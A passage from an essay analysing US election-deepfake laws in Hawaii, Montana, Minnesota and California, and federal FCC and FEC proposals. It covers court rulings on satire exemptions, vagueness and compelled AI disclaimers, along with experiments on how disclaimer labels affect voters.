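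The other matter involved two political committees with the acronyms "ASS PAC" and "TROLL". The allegation was that a committee had raised money by falsely claiming to act for a congressional candidate. Two commissioners accepted that the committees were satirical. The FEC first split 3–3 on whether there was reason to believe the law had been broken, and in February 2021 it voted 4–2 to drop the case as a matter of prosecutorial discretion.

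The Kid Rock dispute is weak evidence about deepfakes because the commissioners had to decide whether Ritchie was really running for office, which depended on his own plans, and nobody had fabricated an opponent's words. The ASS PAC case is closer because it involved an accusation of fraud. It shows that six political appointees can divide evenly over whether the same material is a joke. Neither respondent was punished, but a speaker who reads those files would not feel safe.

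Public Citizen has the better argument on principle. Courts routinely decide whether someone meant to deceive, and the actual malice test that IFS accepts for defamation also depends on the speaker's state of mind. Roberts was protecting a group from an inquiry into its motives for making a genuine argument about the Senate. Whether someone who fabricated a clip meant people to believe it is a much narrower question.

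The exemption's wording is a bigger problem because it requires both a harmless purpose and a harmless effect. A satirist who meant only to joke could lose protection if enough viewers missed the joke. A law could avoid this by requiring the state to prove an intent to deceive, instead of requiring the satirist to qualify for an exemption. IFS's worry about partisan commissioners would remain, and it is a good reason to leave the decision to courts.

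### Hawaii and the "risk" of harm

Act 191 shows that a law with a careful definition can still be vague. It banned recklessly distributing deceptive media in disregard of the "risk of harming the reputation or electoral prospects" of a candidate, or of changing how people voted. The ban ran from February of each even-numbered year until the general election and carried civil and criminal penalties. Alliance Defending Freedom challenged the law for the Babylon Bee, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on January 30, 2026.

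Park held that the law failed strict scrutiny and was also unconstitutionally vague for two reasons, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*. Speakers had to estimate how much risk a post created without any objective standard. And because the law did not require actual harm, enforcement officials would have to judge the risk by their own values, and might judge speech they disliked differently.

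Hawaii could have answered that criminal law often punishes people for ignoring a risk, as with reckless driving. But it is easier to agree on what counts as a crash than on what harms a candidate's prospects, which depends on what voters admire. The fake Trump–Fauci hug raises the same difficulty. The part of the standard about changing how people vote hardly narrowed the law, since nearly every campaign ad tries to do that.

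Park's reasoning is close to IFS's objection to "damaging" and is the best judicial support that objection has received. The support is limited because, in the passage on vagueness, Park criticizes the "risk" standard but not the reasonable-viewer test. A legislature could fix the "risk" standard by requiring actual harm, although lost votes are very hard to prove and the new law would still face strict scrutiny.

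Alliance Defending Freedom told The Washington Times (2026) that Hawaii's legislators also rejected requests for a parody and satire exemption. The law arguably didn't cover obvious jokes anyway, since a reasonable viewer would not believe them, but it did cover deadpan ones.

### Montana's pride flags

Montana's 2025 law, SB 25, exempts satire and parody. It requires a disclaimer on AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either, or otherwise to deceive a voter, as quoted in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The restriction applies for 60 days before voting begins.

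In the spring of 2026, a political committee called Accountability in State Government mailed out altered pictures of state legislators. Some showed legislators holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, a comment on their votes on gender-related bills. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) describes another that showed a legislator pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, a comment on a vote to raise the gas tax. Three candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Christopher Gallus. On April 29, Gallus wrote to Dan Bartel, the committee's treasurer and a former Republican legislator, about a complaint dated April 20. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6.

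On August 20, the day before a court hearing, Gallus said that the images "fall squarely" within the definitions of satire, that he needed no more facts, and that he would dismiss all three complaints. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from Bartel's lawyers, suggests that he was trying to avoid a ruling. Getting this answer took four months and a federal lawsuit, even though Gallus described it as straightforward.

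Gallus treated all the images as satire, but another commissioner might reasonably have separated them. Nobody believes that a gas pump dispenses money, while a voter could believe that a legislator had once held a pride flag. Such a picture could well lose votes in a Republican primary. Two of the lawmakers who objected were running in Republican primaries, according to Drew in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

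Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction on September 16. She held that the promised dismissals did not end the case. She also held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and probably failed strict scrutiny, despite the state's compelling interest in protecting elections. The injunction protects only Bartel and the committee, so Montana can still enforce SB 25 against everyone else. The plaintiffs had also argued that the law was vague, but AI Challenge Watch's summary of the order, in *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, mentions no ruling on that claim.

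So the case is not a precedent on vagueness, but its history is good evidence for IFS's practical point that a parody exemption may not help speakers much during an investigation. The procedure is partly at fault, and Montana could reduce the harm by requiring its commissioner to reject weak complaints within days.

### Minnesota's unwritten exception

Minnesota's prohibition law has no parody exemption. It applies to material "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows real speech or conduct, and it covers anyone who knows or reasonably should know that the material is a deepfake. Someone who carelessly shares a deepfake they believe is genuine could therefore be guilty if they intended to hurt a candidate or influence the election. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and since 2024 a state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or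 office.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged the law in September 2024. Franson had shared Elon Musk's repost of the Harris video, and neither she nor Musk had included the parody label. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025. She also excluded the declaration of one of the state's experts, Jeff Hancock, who had argued that counterspeech could not keep up with deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT, and the declaration cited a journal article that did not exist.

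The Eighth Circuit upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction on February 9, 2026, without deciding whether Minnesota's law is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints the main passages. The court reasoned that reasonable people would not believe that a video labelled as parody was real, so Kohls's videos were not deepfakes under the statute and he had no standing, meaning no injury that entitled him to sue. Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person could believe the unlabelled version. But she had waited sixteen months to challenge a law she had voted for, and the court held that this delay justified denying her the injunction.

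The two plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case. Their lawyers argued in *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues, 2026) that the judges had invented an exception for labelled parody that the legislature never wrote. They added that Supreme Court precedent lets people sue if a law "arguably" covers their speech, and that Kohls's label appeared in the YouTube title but not in the video. Liberty Justice Center's *Kohls v. Ellison* describes a supporting brief with a similar argument about the unwritten exception. The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

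The petition raised a fair concern about predictability. Someone reading the statute would not learn that a label makes a realistic fake lawful, and Minnesota's own courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law. The court's interpretation is still sensible, because a clear label does affect what a reasonable viewer believes. It leaves Kohls fairly safe on his own channel but gives much less protection to people who share his work, because the same video may be lawful where he posted it and a crime when someone else reposts it without the title.

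The constitutional question is still open in Minnesota. The trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a separate suit by X Corp. In December 2025, Judge Provinzino dismissed X's Section 230 claim but did not address its First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X has since amended its complaint. The state has asked her to dismiss the new complaint too, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

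## Compelled disclaimers on political ads

Most states that regulate election deepfakes let campaigns run them with a label. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) notes that in most of these states the label is required only on ads showing a candidate doing or saying something that did not happen. An argument that succeeded only against outright bans would leave most of the state laws in place.

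It might even help them, because a judge who strikes down a ban usually points to a less restrictive alternative, and a label is an obvious one. Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), but wrote that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". Opponents of disclosure laws therefore need a separate argument against compelled disclaimers, which are statements the government requires speakers to include in their own messages. IFS made two such arguments in 2024, one to each agency.

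### How much of a radio ad the statements fill

Federal law already requires spoken statements in many radio ads. A candidate for federal office must approve the message on air, and an outside group must say who paid, give a web address, say that no candidate authorised the ad, and accept responsibility for it. The FCC's proposal would have added one more sentence: "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." Smith conceded that each statement may seem trivial by itself but told the FCC, without giving figures, that together they would take up a significant part of a 30-second ad.

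The table's estimate uses the wording in Smith's filing and assumes a group with a three-word name, a web address that takes five words to say, and an announcer who reads 150 words a minute.

| Spoken statement | Words | Seconds | Share of a 30-second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside group's sponsorship statement | 30 | 12.0 | 40% |
| FCC's AI sentence | 13 | 5.2 | 17% |
| Both | 43 | 17.2 | 57% |

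The two statements would take about 14 seconds, or 48 percent of the ad, even at a brisk 180 words a minute. A candidate's approval line is shorter, at roughly 13 words, so adding the AI sentence would double the length of the disclaimer.

Smith is right that the time adds up, but the sponsorship statement accounts for most of it, and the AI label alone would take about five seconds. The estimate also depends on those seconds coming out of the advertiser's time. The FCC would have let stations air the notice immediately before the ad, so the advertiser might have lost no time.

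The Supreme Court has rejected a similar complaint. In *Citizens United*, the group behind a film about Hillary Clinton objected that the spoken disclaimer took up four seconds of each ad, two of which lasted only ten seconds. Eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement. An objection about lost time is therefore unlikely to defeat an AI label requirement unless the label is much longer than the FCC's, or a court applies a stricter test to AI labels than to sponsorship statements.

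Smith also complained that the FCC had counted the costs to stations but not to campaigns, many of which are small and run by volunteers. The United States has nearly 520,000 elected officials, and many thousands of campaigns would have had to check their ads against the FCC's definition and answer complaints from opponents. FIRE (2024) also warned the FCC that political opponents would manipulate the complaint process. This burden seems more serious than the five seconds because it also affects campaigns whose ads need no label, though a narrower definition would reduce it.

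### The optional label

Public Citizen's petition to the FEC offered a safe harbour, under which a campaign could avoid liability for a fake by prominently disclosing that the words and actions in it were fictitious. The label would have been optional, and the Institute for Free Speech (IFS) noted that the FEC had no power to require it. IFS replied that many speakers may believe such a disclaimer "would detract from their message" and leave it out. The FEC would then have to decide whether the ad was "damaging" and whether it was a parody, and IFS thought the agency could not do this consistently.

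The burden of an optional label depends on whether the unlabelled ad would otherwise be legal. If a campaign fabricates a clip of its opponent and the clip amounts to fraud, the safe harbour lets the campaign lawfully publish something it otherwise could not, so it has little reason to object. But if the First Amendment already protects a satirist's video, the law makes her choose between spoiling the joke and risking a penalty. IFS's objection to the optional label is therefore only as strong as its objection to the underlying rule.

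### Who paid and what the ad shows

Courts have tended to uphold laws that require political speakers to disclose who is paying for their speech. The Supreme Court upheld rules that made campaigns and groups report their donors and spending in *Buckley v. Valeo*, and it applied the same approach to sponsorship statements inside ads in *Citizens United*. The Court calls its test for these laws exacting scrutiny, but the test is milder than the one Justice Kennedy called by that name in *Alvarez*. A disclosure requirement needs only a substantial relation to a sufficiently important government interest, and informing voters about who is speaking to them counts as one.

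The Court has been much stricter when the government dictates other parts of a message. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it struck down a North Carolina rule that required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached charities. The state argued that the rule compelled only statements of fact. The Court answered that compelled facts can burden speech as much as compelled opinions, and that the state could publish the figures itself.

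*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned California's rules for pregnancy centres that oppose abortion. Centres without a medical licence had to say so in their advertising. The Court held that this burden was unjustified, noting that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

States have more freedom to require disclosures in commercial advertising. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they can require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that prevent deception and are not unduly burdensome. Burniston (2025), who favours a role for both the FCC and the FEC, discusses the *Zauderer* test as one of the limits on regulating political speech. But the Supreme Court developed the test for commercial advertising, and a campaign ad is political speech, so a state probably cannot rely on it to justify a disclaimer requirement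 for campaign ads.

The best argument for treating an AI label like a sponsorship statement builds on Public Citizen's point to the FEC that a fabricated clip misleads voters about who is speaking. A label saying the candidate never spoke the words corrects this mistake without expressing any view on her policies. *Riley* offers some support, because the Court said in a footnote that a state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals, which is also a fact about the speaker. The FCC made the argument more generally in the Federal Register (2024), saying it only wanted the public to be able to "evaluate such ads for themselves".

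Unlike a sponsorship statement, Michigan's label comments on whether the ad's content is true. It states that the video has been "manipulated" by technical means and that the words or actions in it never happened, so the speaker has to undercut its own ad. The label can also mislead. The Senate Republicans' ad from March 2026 showed a fake James Talarico presenting the real Talarico's own words. Michigan's wording would describe that video accurately, since he never gave the performance, but some viewers would conclude that he had never expressed those views.

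So the label's wording and coverage should matter a great deal. A label saying that a candidate did not speak the words in a clip is close to identifying the speaker. The FCC's sentence is further from that, because it names a type of software and leaves viewers to guess what the software did. It would also have been required on harmless ads. The FCC itself listed multilingual ads in the candidate's own voice among AI's benefits. An ad that used AI to address Spanish speakers would have carried the same label as one that fabricated an opponent's confession.

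The sponsorship cases don't clearly cover either kind of label, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on either. A court that applied strict scrutiny to both would still have reason to treat the narrower one more favorably.

### The satire label and the audio label

AB 2839 let people publish satirical deepfakes if they added a notice that the media had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to be at least as large as any other text on screen. In Christopher Kohls's mock Kamala Harris ad, a notice that size filled the frame. Goldman (2024), in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, quotes Mendez's finding that the notice made the video "almost unviewable".

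The October 2024 injunction left only the law's disclosure rule for audio-only content in force. That rule required a clearly spoken notice at the beginning and end of a recording, and at least every two minutes in longer ones. IFS had complained to the FCC about this kind of spoken notice less than two weeks before the injunction. The exception is understandable, since a spoken notice takes up time but does not cover the rest of the message.

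The exception lasted less than a year. In August 2025, Mendez gave final judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta* and struck down all of AB 2839. He held that even the parts a court might have separated from the rest were underinclusive, meaning that they left out too much of the problem they were supposed to address.

California, which the Campaign Legal Center supported in the case, asked for the satire label to be judged under the milder test that applies to campaign finance disclosures. Mendez refused, writing that satirists do creative work, so any compelled statement intrudes on their expression. He also held, citing *Riley* and *NIFLA*, that a law compelling transparency in non-commercial speech must pass strict scrutiny in any event.

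Mendez rejected the label requirement because the label would often take up the entire screen. He compared it with a label that the Ninth Circuit had rejected in 2019 because it would have occupied 20 percent of an advertisement. He also wrote that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke".

Mendez also rejected the idea that the label was optional. He said the safe harbour offered "no refuge at all", because anyone making political satire with AI would feel compelled to add the notice to avoid a penalty. This is the best judicial support for IFS's objection to the FEC petition, although Mendez was describing satirists, and Public Citizen had proposed a separate, label-free exemption for parody.

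Mendez's first reason probably does not help a campaign that fabricates a serious attack ad, because the ad has no joke to protect. His second reason would help, but it is too broad if a court takes it literally. A sponsorship statement is also compelled in non-commercial speech, and the Supreme Court upheld one under the milder test in *Citizens United*. An appeals court could avoid the conflict by limiting Mendez's rule to statements about what an ad shows.

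The 20 percent comparison is only a rough warning to states, since it sets no fixed limit. By the estimate above, the FCC's AI sentence would take 17 percent of a 30-second radio ad but 35 percent of a 15-second one. The 2019 case also concerned commercial advertising, where governments normally have more freedom to require labels than in politics.

Robert Weissman, then Public Citizen's executive director, responded to the 2024 ruling in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). He said that 20 states had laws with the same core approach of labeling manipulated content, and that California's text-size rule was one of several unusual features that might have influenced Mendez. His reading was fair at the time because the 2024 order had left room for narrower labels, but it seems weaker since a federal judge blocked Montana's law for one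 political committee in September 2026. That law was also a disclosure law, and the judge's objections went well beyond text size.

### What labels do to voters

Experiments support IFS's basic claim that a label can hurt the speaker. In 2024, Scott Brennen's team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed about 1,000 people ads for invented county commission candidates. Some ads carried Michigan's label, some carried Florida's label saying that generative AI helped create the video, and some had no label. The researchers also varied the candidates' party. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy each candidate was and how accurate the ad was.

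Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels hurt candidates who used AI, but that the effects were "pretty small". People gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not necessarily to those from the opposing party, whom they had already rated poorly. The effects were small partly because many viewers missed the labels. As many as 37 percent did not recall seeing any language about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

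The results for attack ads surprised Brennen. A label lowered ratings of the attacking candidate but didn't raise ratings of the candidate under attack. This complicates the case for disclosure laws, because if the same thing happens with real deepfakes, a label would hurt the campaign that made the clip without repairing the reputation of the person in it. That may still deter campaigns from making fakes. But voters knew nothing else about these invented candidates, and might react differently to a fake of a politician they already know.

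A 2026 experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants measured the effect of a disclaimer separately from the effect of AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes two versions of a mock mayoral ad with the same script, one made without AI and the other using AI to create the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Approval fell sharply when the label appeared, even on the ad made without AI.

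Consultants make these ads for a living and have an interest in fewer labels, so other researchers should repeat the test. The result is still useful because the drop on the ordinary ad can only have come from the label. A state may decide that a campaign deserves to lose trust for fabricating an opponent's words. It's harder to defend a label that makes a campaign lose as much trust for an AI-assisted translation. But losing trust doesn't by itself make the label unconstitutional, since a sponsorship statement that reveals an unpopular donor can also lose a campaign votes.

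Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the setting:

- Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested written policy arguments on 1,601 Americans. More than nine in ten believed the labels, but the arguments persuaded them just as well.
- *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tested 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, and found that people judge campaign outreach more harshly when they know that AI is involved.
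- MediaScience, a research firm, tested four kinds of AI label on video ads in general and found no loss in performance, according to TV Technology's *Study*.

None of these tested a fabricated recording of a candidate. The result for written arguments probably applies least to such recordings, because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, while a recording persuades people mainly if they think it is real. A label saying the recording is fake removes that reason to believe it, if viewers notice the label.

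Getting viewers to notice a disclaimer may be the hardest part of drafting a disclosure law. In the consultants' experiment, larger type reduced trust in the ad, while many viewers missed the smaller type. California required large type and lost in court. A state that requires smaller type to avoid the same result may find that a third of viewers never see the disclaimer, and would then have trouble proving that it protects anyone.
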